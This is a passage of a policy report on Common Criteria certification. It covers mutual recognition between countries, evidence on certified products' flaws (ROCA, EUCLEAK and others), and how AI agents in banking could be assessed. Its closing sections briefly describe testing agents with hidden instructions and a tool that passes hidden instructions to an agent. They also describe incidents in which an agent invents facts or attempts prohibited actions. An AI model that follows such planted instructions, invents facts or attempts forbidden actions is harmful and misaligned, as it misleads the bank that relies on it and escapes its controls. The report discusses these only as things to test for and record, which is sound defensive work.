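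All 26 governments ratified the revised arrangement on 8 September 2014. Under the terms in Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*, members recognise a certificate if the product claims EAL1 or EAL2, or if it meets a collaborative profile, which may include requirements up to EAL4. Evaluations already under way could finish under the old rules, and members kept recognising re-certifications and maintenance updates under those rules until 8 September 2017.

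If a German laboratory evaluates a firewall at EAL4 against the vendor's own security target, German buyers can rely on all of the work. Other CCRA countries recognize the certificate as equivalent to EAL2, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), describes the same rule.

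The governments said they wanted to raise the security of certified products without raising costs or delaying them. Dag Ströman, the Swedish official who chaired the management committee, added that vendors might otherwise have to certify a product several times against "similar but disparate national requirements". Recognising less could improve security because an EAL4 certificate for claims the vendor wrote itself is hard to compare with anything, and the governments hoped that shared requirements and tests would give results that another country could repeat.

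Laboratories were less convinced. In atsec's *The Price to Pay* (2012), lead evaluator Rasma Mozuraite Araby pointed out that a recognised certificate spreads the cost of an evaluation over a worldwide market. A government that needed more than EAL2, or a function missing from the collaborative profile, would have to go outside the arrangement and bear the cost alone. If three governments each insisted on their own evaluation at $300,000, the bottom of the old EAL4 price range, the total could reach $900,000, although the vendor could reuse much of its paperwork. Laboratories earn money from deep evaluations and so had an interest in the matter, but their objection about cost is sound.

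Helmut Kurth, also of atsec, argued in *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013) that the reform missed the real problem, which was that the arrangement had never properly specified how competent schemes and laboratories must be, or how members should oversee them so that results were comparable. A year after the Paris meeting, the official website listed 119 protection profiles, none of them collaborative. The first collaborative ones appeared in February 2015, more than five months after the cap took effect.

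The allowance up to EAL4 has also meant little for firewalls, because the network-device profile they use requires only the lightest vulnerability search.

### Who issues and who accepts

Every member accepts certificates, but only some issue them. A September 2026 copy of the Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* lists 18 countries that issue certificates, including the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, India, Germany and France, and 18 that only accept them. When the governments ratified the revision in 2014, 17 countries issued certificates and 9 only accepted them, so nearly all the growth since then has been among countries that only accept them.

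The United Kingdom helped write the Common Criteria, but it stopped issuing certificates on 1 October 2019. Its National Cyber Security Centre judged that running a scheme was no longer a good use of its resources, because evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to overall security and British buyers and developers showed limited demand for certificates. New Zealand, which had shared a scheme with Australia, gave up its issuing status in 2021 to reflect how much effort it was putting in. Singapore left the arrangement altogether in 2015 for lack of resources, returned a year later and began issuing certificates in 2019.

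None of these countries cited poor evaluations elsewhere as its reason. The British decision still reflects badly on the Common Criteria, because an experienced government no longer thought the work worth doing. But it is weak evidence that Britain mistrusted other countries' evaluations, since it continued to accept everyone else's certificates.

More countries now belong to the arrangement, although its members promise less about most certificates. This is therefore not a breakdown, in which members would refuse each other's certificates or leave in large numbers. Five countries joined between December 2024 and August 2025, bringing the total to 36. The members met in Tokyo in April 2026, and India has taken the chair of the board that develops the standard, according to Onmanorama's *India assumes chair of Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB)* (2026). Members also continue to issue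 certificates. The sec-certs list of all Common Criteria certificates includes two dated 1 June 2026, one from France for smart-card software at EAL4+ and one from the United States for a Juniper network switch at EAL1.

### Europe's smart cards

European countries, by contrast, widened mutual recognition in one field under their own agreement, SOG-IS, named after the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security. SOG-IS (1999) had an exception for classified information much like the one in the worldwide agreement. SOG-IS (2010) provided for "technical domains", product types in which members recognise evaluations above the usual EAL4 limit.

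One such domain was smart cards and similar devices. When the agreement took effect, members recognised only four national bodies as competent to certify in this domain, those of Germany, France, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands, according to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*. This made trust much easier, because a French certifier had to know three foreign counterparts instead of more than a dozen. The products were also similar, and European specialists kept a common catalogue of attacks on smart cards and a common way of scoring their difficulty, so when a Dutch laboratory reported that a card had resisted a power-measurement attack, a German reviewer knew roughly what the laboratory had tried.

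France and Germany have since made a smaller agreement, for quick evaluations with a fixed time limit. In the text published by France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, the participants plan to build trust in each other's technical judgement and work from a common approach.

The European Union has replaced its members' national schemes with EUCC. According to the European Commission regulation that set it up, EUCC builds on the SOG-IS agreement. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, drafted a first version in 2020, and certification bodies have been able to issue EUCC certificates since February 2025. EU law requires every member state to recognise these certificates, whether or not its officials trust the country that issued them.

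CSEC's *CCRA-certificate approval* (2025) explains that national bodies in the EU could not issue new certificates under their old schemes after 27 February 2026, and that private certification bodies would take over. But the worldwide arrangement requires a government to do the certifying or supervise it. Seven of the 18 issuing countries are in the EU, so many new certificates could have lost recognition outside the EU.

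The two sides agreed to add a step in which a government body licenses the private certifier and its laboratory, then reviews each certificate that is to carry the CCRA mark. In Sweden that body is CSEC, which reads the security target and the evaluation technical report, among other documents. If it finds a problem, the product keeps its European certificate but does not get the worldwide mark. European vendors therefore still need only one evaluation, but they must submit another application, pay another fee and go through another review.

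### Unequal rigour, different methods or politics?

Countries might recognise fewer of each other's certificates because some schemes are careless, because schemes use different methods, or because governments want to protect their own security and industries. Different methods are probably the main reason for the 2014 cap on recognition.

The terms of the cap suggest the same explanation. The same laboratory in the same country can get recognition up to EAL4 if it follows a collaborative profile, but only up to EAL2 if it does not. Smart cards also fit this explanation, since recognition reached the highest levels where everyone tried the same attacks. Kurth describes how much schemes could differ. While helping to draft a profile for operating systems, Kurth asked whether the evaluator of an open-source product could look at its publicly available source code. One scheme first responded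 that this "would destroy comparability of evaluations".

Carelessness is harder to assess as a cause. Vendors and laboratories complained about inconsistent results, but they published no comparison of different countries' work. If a few weak schemes had been the main worry, members could have challenged them at their five-yearly reassessments. But every change to the arrangement needed unanimous consent, and members could agree on a cap for everyone much more easily than on an accusation against a particular member.

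The exception for classified information already existed in 2000, so national security cannot explain the change in 2014. American policy may have contributed, since NIAP was abandoning the assurance levels at the time and had little use for foreign certificates at EAL4. Politics better explains who stayed out, because a government may not want recognition even when a common method makes it possible. China has adopted the text of the Common Criteria as a national standard but does not appear on the membership list. Its Cybersecurity Law requires firewalls and certain other products to pass certification or testing by an institution that the Chinese authorities approve. Russia is not a member either and certifies security products itself.

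Members also add their own requirements. An American agency using commercial products to protect classified information must choose them from a separate NSA list. According to Rolf, that programme may require stronger security options that NIAP leaves to the vendor.

### Did vendors shop between countries?

A recognised certificate counts the same whichever country issues it, so a vendor has as much reason to look for a lenient national scheme as for a lenient laboratory. Vendors do use foreign schemes, even when their own countries have one. sec-certs' *EUCC* shows that Cisco, an American company, had a range of its network switches certified in the Netherlands in December 2025. Combitech's *Current certifications*, a page from a private Swedish certifier, lists office printers from Kyocera of Japan.

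The Kyocera case is weak evidence that some vendors certify abroad to avoid a protection profile. The security target claims EAL2 and no profile, although a collaborative profile for printers and copiers has existed since 2022. EAL2 is the highest level that members recognise without such a profile, so Kyocera can choose its own requirements and still have a certificate that 36 countries accept. That choice is not evidence of whether Swedish evaluators are lenient, though. Cisco may have wanted a European certificate for European customers, and other vendors may go abroad because the queue is shorter or because NIAP has no profile for their product.

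The closest documented case of shopping between countries is still the tachograph profile that the French side took to an English laboratory, but it did so to embarrass the British government. Researchers could compare countries by the flaws found after certification, as they could compare laboratories. Until they do, such shopping is plausible but unproven. The cap should have made it less rewarding, because a lenient scheme can waive fewer requirements at EAL2 than at EAL4.

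### Could an agent's certificate cross a border?

No international arrangement for agents exists, and the largest AI powers are not regulating the same thing.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | AI Act | White House Accord, NIST guidelines | 2023 measures on generative AI services |
| Force | Binding, strictest for listed high-risk uses | Voluntary | Binding for services offered to the public |
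| Who assesses | Usually the provider itself, with outside bodies for some systems | Auditors the companies hire | The provider or an assessor it appoints, before officials review the filing |

The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring, because the technical standards were not ready. Those standards matter for recognition because a provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The Act lets a foreign body do a European assessor's work only if its country has an agreement with the Union. A bank's triage of money-laundering alerts is not on the list of high-risk uses, so even a finished European system might produce no certificate for the example agent.

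The United States has the opposite difficulty. No American agency certifies agents or supervises those who assess them, so another government would have nothing official to recognise. The Agent Reliability Profile is not official either, so under a rule like the CCRA's, a Level 3 Profile could not qualify until a public body took responsibility for the assessor. Chinese filings are official, but they partly concern whether a service's output is politically acceptable in China, and no foreign government will want to recognise that judgement.

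Parts of an assessment could still travel. Suppose a bank uses the money-laundering agent in New York and Frankfurt, on the same platform.

**Test methods** should be the easiest part to share between countries. Assessors in both cities could draw hidden instructions from one published list of attacks and score them the same way, as the smart-card specialists did. An open-ended search for new attacks on the shared model and instructions is also worth sharing. If five countries each commissioned the 20 days of skilled work in the earlier example, the total would be 100 days, compared with 30 if one country commissioned it and all five spent two days each checking the result.

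**Evidence formats** could also be shared across jurisdictions, provided they include results as well as verdicts. Suppose New York accepts a failure rate below 1% and Frankfurt requires one below 0.1%. A clean record of 300 runs satisfies New York. If the bank sends Frankfurt the full results, and the cases are relevant there, Frankfurt needs only another 2,700 clean runs. If the bank sends only a certificate that reads "pass", Frankfurt needs 3,000 new ones.

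**Platform tests** come next. If an assessor has shown that no agent on the platform can move money, they have tested software that both offices use, so Frankfurt would need to check only its own credentials and settings.

The bank's legal duties will still be national. Countries set different reporting thresholds, so 300 structuring alerts built around the American threshold could test the wrong one in Germany. Regulators will also want to decide for themselves how many missed criminals are acceptable. A government is also unlikely to let foreign assessors examine the internals of a model it considers important to national security, and without that access those assessors may have to rely on another country's findings for the deepest tests.

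Time is another obstacle. Recognised Common Criteria certificates now stay on the international list for five years, which leaves time for a review like Sweden's. The example agent's Profile lasts a month at most, so a two-week review would use up half its life. Countries would do better to approve assessors and methods in advance and then accept each result automatically.

Mutual recognition for AI agents will most likely start with a small group of financial regulators who already know one another and agree on tests for one kind of agent. Countries without their own assessors may then accept the group's results, much as the number of accepting countries doubled under the Common Criteria. A treaty covering all agents would probably promise very little, because it could include only what every member was willing to trust. This forecast would look wrong if, by the end of 2028, a major regulator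 accepted foreign Level 3 Profiles across many uses without repeating the tests of the agents' judgment.

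## Were certified products safer in practice?

Governments that accept one another's certificates assume that a certified product is safer than an uncertified one. Researchers could test this by pairing similar products, such as two firewalls of about the same age, size and popularity, only one of which is certified. They would give the same attackers the same amount of time with each product and count the serious flaws they found. Equal scrutiny matters because a product that many people attack will have more known flaws than an equally weak product that nobody looks at.

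Neither the American government's audit of its own scheme nor the largest study of Common Criteria certificates made this comparison. Both contain partial evidence, some of it favourable to certification.

### The audit of 2006

When GAO audited NIAP, it found that nobody had measured whether the evaluations worked. Laboratories knew which flaws they had found and which ones vendors had fixed, but NIAP had never collected this information. Its officials blamed the nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors. GAO thought NIAP could collect summary figures without violating those agreements.

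Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, 15 reported benefits. Eleven said the products helped them make purchasing decisions, nine said they got thorough and accurate documentation, and one mentioned greater standardisation. GAO's list of benefits does not include a fall in security incidents, and an agency could get every benefit on it from products that were no harder to break into than unevaluated ones.

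The best evidence for the scheme is that vendors fixed flaws before their products were certified. NIAP officials told GAO that evaluators found software flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. With 127 products evaluated by February 2006, that would be roughly 250 to 380 fixes. At the typical price of $250,000 per evaluation, each fix cost around $100,000. Whether the fixes were worth that much depends on how serious the flaws were, and GAO had no data on this. Vendors could also remove a flawed feature from the evaluation instead of fixing it.

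Evaluations may also have improved how vendors work. Officials at six of the seven vendors GAO visited said evaluations had a positive influence on development, and one expected the improvements to carry over to its other products. Laboratories said vendors often adopted the test methods and documentation for their own quality checks. If the improvements do carry over, certification also makes some uncertified products safer, and comparing certified with uncertified products would understate its value. However, all these accounts come from people who ran the scheme, earned money from it or had paid to take part.

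### Matching certificates to known flaws

Janovsky and colleagues' sec-certs study examined what happened to products after certification by comparing 5,356 active and archived certificates with the National Vulnerability Database, NIST's public catalogue of security flaws. Each flaw has a CVE number and a list of the products and versions it affects. Certificates do not use the catalogue's product names, so the researchers wrote software to match certificates to catalogue entries. The software accepted a match if the vendor was the same, the main version numbers agreed, and the product's name in the catalogue was close enough to the certificate's title.

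The software matched 684 certificates to products in the catalogue, and 362 of those certificates had at least one known vulnerability. To check the matching, two researchers reviewed by hand every match for a random sample of 100 matched certificates and found that 89% of the matches were correct.

It is tempting to turn this into a failure rate, but the answer depends on the denominator:

362 / 5,356 = 7%

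362 / 684 = 53%

The 7% figure counts the products on the other 4,672 certificates as having no known flaws, when the software had only failed to find a matching name for them. Many of these certificates are for smart cards, whose makers rarely use the catalogue. Smart cards make up about a third of all certificates, and leaving them out would raise the figure to nearly 10%. The 53% figure covers only the 684 matched products and is probably too high, since products often get a name in the catalogue because somebody has reported a flaw in them. The true share could be anywhere between the two figures, and we would also need the same figure for uncertified products to tell whether certification helped.

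Of the vulnerabilities, 59% became public after the product's certification date, so evaluations missed many flaws, as any laboratory would. The other 41% were already public at certification. Missing a public flaw is a worse failure, but the 41% may overstate how often this happened. The matching software let a certified version 5.1.2 match a catalogue entry for version 5.1, so it could count a flaw that the vendor had already repaired. It also counted flaws in parts of the product outside the target of evaluation. Certification documents often do not say which patches a product includes, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 41% were real oversights.

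Janovsky and colleagues made one comparison with products outside the scheme, using an earlier study of open-source software. The most common types of weakness in certified products were buffer overflows, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory, and poor input checking. The eight most common types in the open-source study were all among the top fifteen for certified products. The two groups therefore have many types of flaw in common, but the comparison does not show which group has more flaws.

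### Did higher levels help?

If deeper examination makes products safer, products with higher evaluation assurance levels should have fewer flaws. Janovsky and colleagues tested this with Spearman's rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 (the two rankings are reversed) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the rankings are identical). They left out smart cards and counted only flaws that became public while the product's certificate was valid.

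| Measure of the evaluation | ρ with number of flaws | ρ with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation assurance level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Depth of vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Procedures for handling reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The correlation between a product's level and its number of flaws was too weak to distinguish from chance. The correlation with severity was moderate (−0.28) and statistically significant, so products at higher levels tended to have less serious flaws. Level accounts for about 8% (0.28²) of the variation in the severity rankings.

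A vendor with good procedures for handling reports should have a safer product, but it may also publish more of the flaws it learns about, which could explain the last row. The researchers tested only for negative correlations, so this row is only a hint. Still, a scheme that judged vendors by their number of published flaws could penalize those that disclose more of them.

The type of product could distort all these correlations. Operating systems contain far more code than network switches and attract more researchers, so they have more known flaws at any level. Suppose that a deeper evaluation cuts flaws by a fifth, and that most operating systems are at EAL4 and most switches at EAL2. With invented numbers:

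| | EAL2 | EAL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems | 20 products, 50 flaws each | 80 products, 40 flaws each |
| Network switches | 80 products, 5 flaws each | 20 products, 4 flaws each |
| Average for the level | 14 flaws | 32.8 flaws |

EAL4 is better for both types of product, yet its average is more than twice as high. The real data could hide a benefit in the same way, or show a false one if the products submitted for high levels happen to be simple ones with milder flaws. Researchers could get a clearer answer by comparing levels within one product type and adjusting for how widely people use each product.

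### ROCA

The most serious known failure of a highly certified product involved chips made by Infineon. In January 2017, researchers from Masaryk University and their partners found that attackers could work out the secret keys that many of these chips generated. They named the flaw ROCA, after the title of their paper.

The keys were for RSA, a widely used method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA device picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product N. Anyone who recovers p and q from N can sign documents as the key's owner. Recovering them is practically impossible if the primes are random and large enough.

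Finding random primes is slow on a small chip, so Infineon's software library took a shortcut. Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith’s Attack*, showed that every prime it produced had the form

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is a known number, the product of the first several primes, and only k and a vary. For a 512-bit key, each prime should have 256 unpredictable bits. But M takes up 219 of them, which leaves 37 bits for k and 62 for a, or 99 in all.

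An attacker who guesses the value of a correctly knows the remainder when p is divided by M. A method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith published in the 1990s can then find the rest of p, provided the attacker already knows about half of its bits. There were still far too many values of a to try, so Nemec and colleagues replaced M with a smaller number that divides it. This left just enough known bits for Coppersmith's method and far fewer values to guess. On rented computers, breaking a 1,024-bit key would cost at most $76 and breaking a 2,048-bit key at most about $40,000, with average costs half as high. The attacker would need only the public key, not physical access to the card.

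The affected chips had passed demanding evaluations. One chip in sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* was certified at EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5, the deepest vulnerability analysis in the standard. Its certificate is listed as valid from June 2015 to June 2020, more than two years after the flaw was publicly disclosed in October 2017. Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function* confirms that Germany's BSI had certified the function and that nobody had found a mathematical weakness during certification.

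Part of the explanation may be that evaluators checked the wrong thing. The chips' random number generator worked properly, and the weakness came from what the library did with its output. Nemec and colleagues report that the library came without source code, even for certification. They had no code either, but they noticed that a large collection of keys lacked the statistical pattern that random primes would produce. An evaluator with a few thousand keys and the same idea could have noticed this too, although devising the attack took much more expertise. Patel concludes more harshly that even an analysis meant to ensure resistance to highly capable attackers is not guaranteed to anticipate new cryptanalysis.

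### Who had the faulty chips?

In its *Public disclosure*, the Masaryk laboratory CRoCS said it had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys and that the total could be a hundred or a thousand times higher. Nemec and colleagues found vulnerable keys in 10 of the 41 laptop models they tested. In Estonia, where citizens use identity cards to sign documents and vote online, more than half of a sample of 130,152 citizens' keys were vulnerable.

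The researchers told Infineon about the problem on 1 February 2017 and agreed to wait eight months before publishing. Estonia should have learned of it in that time, since its government depended on the cards more than almost any other. On 20 June an affected Austrian provider sent all EU members a memo that named two vulnerable signature cards and mentioned a weakness in a cryptographic library, but did not name Infineon.

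Certificates often refer to one another, because a card maker that builds on a certified chip cites the chip's certificate. Janovsky and colleagues tested whether a reader of the memo could have found the Estonian card by following these references. The two named cards led to two Infineon chips, and more than a hundred certificates referred to those chips. The Estonian card's certificate was not among them, because the card used a different chip with the same faulty library. To find it, a reader had to work out that the chips shared version 1.02.013 of the library, then start again from every chip that contained that version. The public catalogue was not much help either, because its entry for ROCA at first listed mainly laptops and omitted most of the affected smart cards.

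The card's manufacturer, Gemalto, also had a duty to tell its customer. According to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, a Gemalto representative claimed to have warned Estonia in June, while Estonian agencies said the information was very vague and that they learned of the flaw from the Czech researchers in late August. Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA) concluded that both the vendors and the international warning system had failed it. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) explains that the system was designed for incidents that had already done damage, so it worked badly for a flaw nobody had yet exploited.

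Estonia recovered well once it learned of the flaw. It suspended the certificates that let 760,000 cards work online and allowed people to update their cards over the internet. By the end of March 2018, holders had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95% of those in electronic use, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). RIA knew of no case in which anyone had misused the flaw. The recovery depended on the cards having a second cryptographic library to switch to, and RIA says the country would have had much worse trouble without it.

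The Masaryk team later examined how far a flaw like this could spread (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024, *Chain of trust*). They mapped 2,712 references among 5,394 certified products and trained software to separate references to a reused component from references to an earlier version. The most relied-on chip was an Infineon chip with the ROCA library, which 77 products depended on directly or through another component. In November 2023, ten chips supported 23% of all valid smart cards. The researchers also read the references for a set of widely reused components and found that about 70% meant one product contained the other.

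This reuse saves money and lets specialists concentrate on the parts that matter most. Schemes try to limit the risk of shared flaws by requiring old components to be re-evaluated every 18 months, but compliance varies. In the *Chain of trust* data, about 1% of Dutch smart-card certificates relied on a component certificate that was too old, compared with 19% of French and 23% of German ones. Some re-evaluations may have gone unpublished, so the real differences could be smaller.

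The team also found that some vendors responded to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covered. This can be legitimate when nobody can update the component, but the practice in general worried the team.

### Three later flaws

TPM-Fail and Minerva, both from 2019, were flaws in how certified chips produced digital signatures. The time a chip took to sign revealed something about its secret key, and an attacker who timed enough signatures could recover the whole key. The discoverers of TPM-Fail named one affected certificate. Janovsky and colleagues followed references and compared firmware versions, and found six that matched.

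Minerva shows how a product can fail even when its certified component comes with adequate warnings. The vulnerable smart card used a certified library with a secure set of functions and a faster set that lacked protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use. The discoverers concluded from the public certification documents that the card's developers had probably used the faster set by mistake. Janovsky and colleagues then found 32 more certificates that referred to the affected versions of the library and whose products might have had the same problem.

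The most recent of these flaws, EUCLEAK, was in another Infineon library. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab showed that someone with a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts, could extract its secret key by measuring the chip's electromagnetic signals. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes a second company's attempt to reproduce the attack at a client's request.

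EUCLEAK was much harder to exploit than ROCA. Swissbit, which makes another affected device, rates EUCLEAK's severity at 4.9 out of 10 in *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024), because an attacker needs the device itself, specialised equipment and advanced expertise. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that BSI, which runs the German scheme, determined that German identity cards were not vulnerable and issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with corrected software.

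### How good is the smart cards' record?

These failures are a handful of cases from thousands of evaluations. Janovsky and colleagues found only two distinct vulnerabilities among all the smart cards in their data, ROCA and a flaw in the chip of Google's Titan security key. Together these affected 23 of about 1,700 certificates. The low number is weak evidence of security, because the industry seldom reports its flaws to the public catalogue and, as EUCLEAK shows, a serious flaw can stay hidden for over a decade.

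The difficulty of the attacks is better evidence. Breaking the chips took new mathematics or specialised measurements, whereas a bent paperclip was enough to compromise the PIN-entry devices. Smart-card evaluators routinely try the known physical attacks, so the remaining flaws tend to be ones few people could find. This fits the link between higher evaluation levels and less severe flaws in other products, though neither finding proves that evaluation was the cause. Chip makers also have a commercial reason to make their products secure, because banks and governments would stop buying chips that were easy to copy.

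Certification also helped after the flaws came to light. The public documents let researchers trace a faulty library through products from many companies and understand what had gone wrong in the Minerva card. An uncertified card would usually have had no such documents. Certification probably made smart cards harder to attack. For firewalls and operating systems, the evidence shows only that evaluators found some flaws and vendors fixed them.

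### What should an agent scheme record?

Agent schemes could avoid this uncertainty by collecting outcome data from the start. The Agent Reliability Profile has no outcome record yet, but AIUC-1 is linked to insurance, so insurance claims could provide useful data on how often assessed agents fail.

The scheme should define an incident before the first assessment. For the money-laundering agent, the definition could include inventing a fact, attempting a prohibited action, following a hidden instruction, and recommending closure of a case that a later review reopens. Banks should report failures even if an analyst or a software control stopped them, because Estonia's experience shows the risk of a warning system that responds only after damage. Each report should also state how many cases the agent handled in the period, since ten incidents in 1,000 cases is a much higher rate than ten in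 a million.

Incident reports will still miss most of the money launderers whom the agent wrongly clears, since nobody may ever discover the mistake. Experienced analysts should re-examine a random sample of cases each month without seeing the agent's recommendation. These reviews also reduce the advantage a bank could get by looking less hard for its own failures.

Assessors should report the number and severity of the flaws they find, and whether the bank fixed each one or narrowed its claim to avoid it. Every assessment contract should let the scheme collect this information and publish summaries of it, to prevent the problem NIAP had with nondisclosure agreements.

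**Machine-readable certificates.** Janovsky and colleagues had to write 25 search patterns just to recognise the certificate numbers that different countries used. They recommend permanent identifiers, standard templates and a stated reason whenever a certificate ends. For agents, the central record could look like this:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | One number, never reused | Links incidents and later assessments to the right Profile |
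| Model | Name and exact version | Finds every agent that uses a faulty model |
| Shared components | Platform, tools and instruction templates, with versions | Finds agents with different models but the same faulty tool |
| Scope | Retail alerts for two suspicious patterns; actions A1 to A4 | Shows whether an incident fell within the claim |
| Status | Ended early after a failed retest | Separates routine expiry from failure |

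The entry for shared components is the one that would have helped Estonia. Suppose a tool for reading uploaded documents turns out to pass hidden instructions to the agent. A warning that named only one bank's agent would miss every other agent with the same tool. With a list of components, the registry could notify all the affected banks within minutes. Patel similarly points out that an evaluator's search for known flaws cannot cover a library the evaluator hasn't been told about. Criminals could use the component lists to find banks with the faulty tool, so the registry should keep those lists confidential and publish the other entries.

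If banks choose which agents to have assessed, they may start with their safest ones, and the assessment will seem to work even if it does nothing. Random selection would solve this. Assessors will be scarce at first, so many agents will have to wait anyway. The scheme could draw lots among agents of similar risk to decide which go first, then monitor the assessed and waiting agents in the same way and compare them.

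Suppose 100 agents take part, half assessed immediately and half after six months, and an unassessed agent has two incidents a year. The waiting group would have about 50 incidents during those six months. If assessment halves the rate, the other group would have about 25. If incidents are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. But if an unassessed agent has only one incident every ten years, the expected numbers are 2.5 and 1.25, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The scheme would then need about 2,000 agents, more than most banks could supply alone, or it would have to count less serious failures as well.

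The comparison between assessed and unassessed agents has to begin before regulators or business partners require assessment. By the time GAO asked for evidence that the evaluations worked, vendors already needed certificates to sell products for national security systems. If Level 3 becomes a standard condition of contracts, few unassessed agents will be left to compare, and those few will probably differ from assessed agents in other ways.
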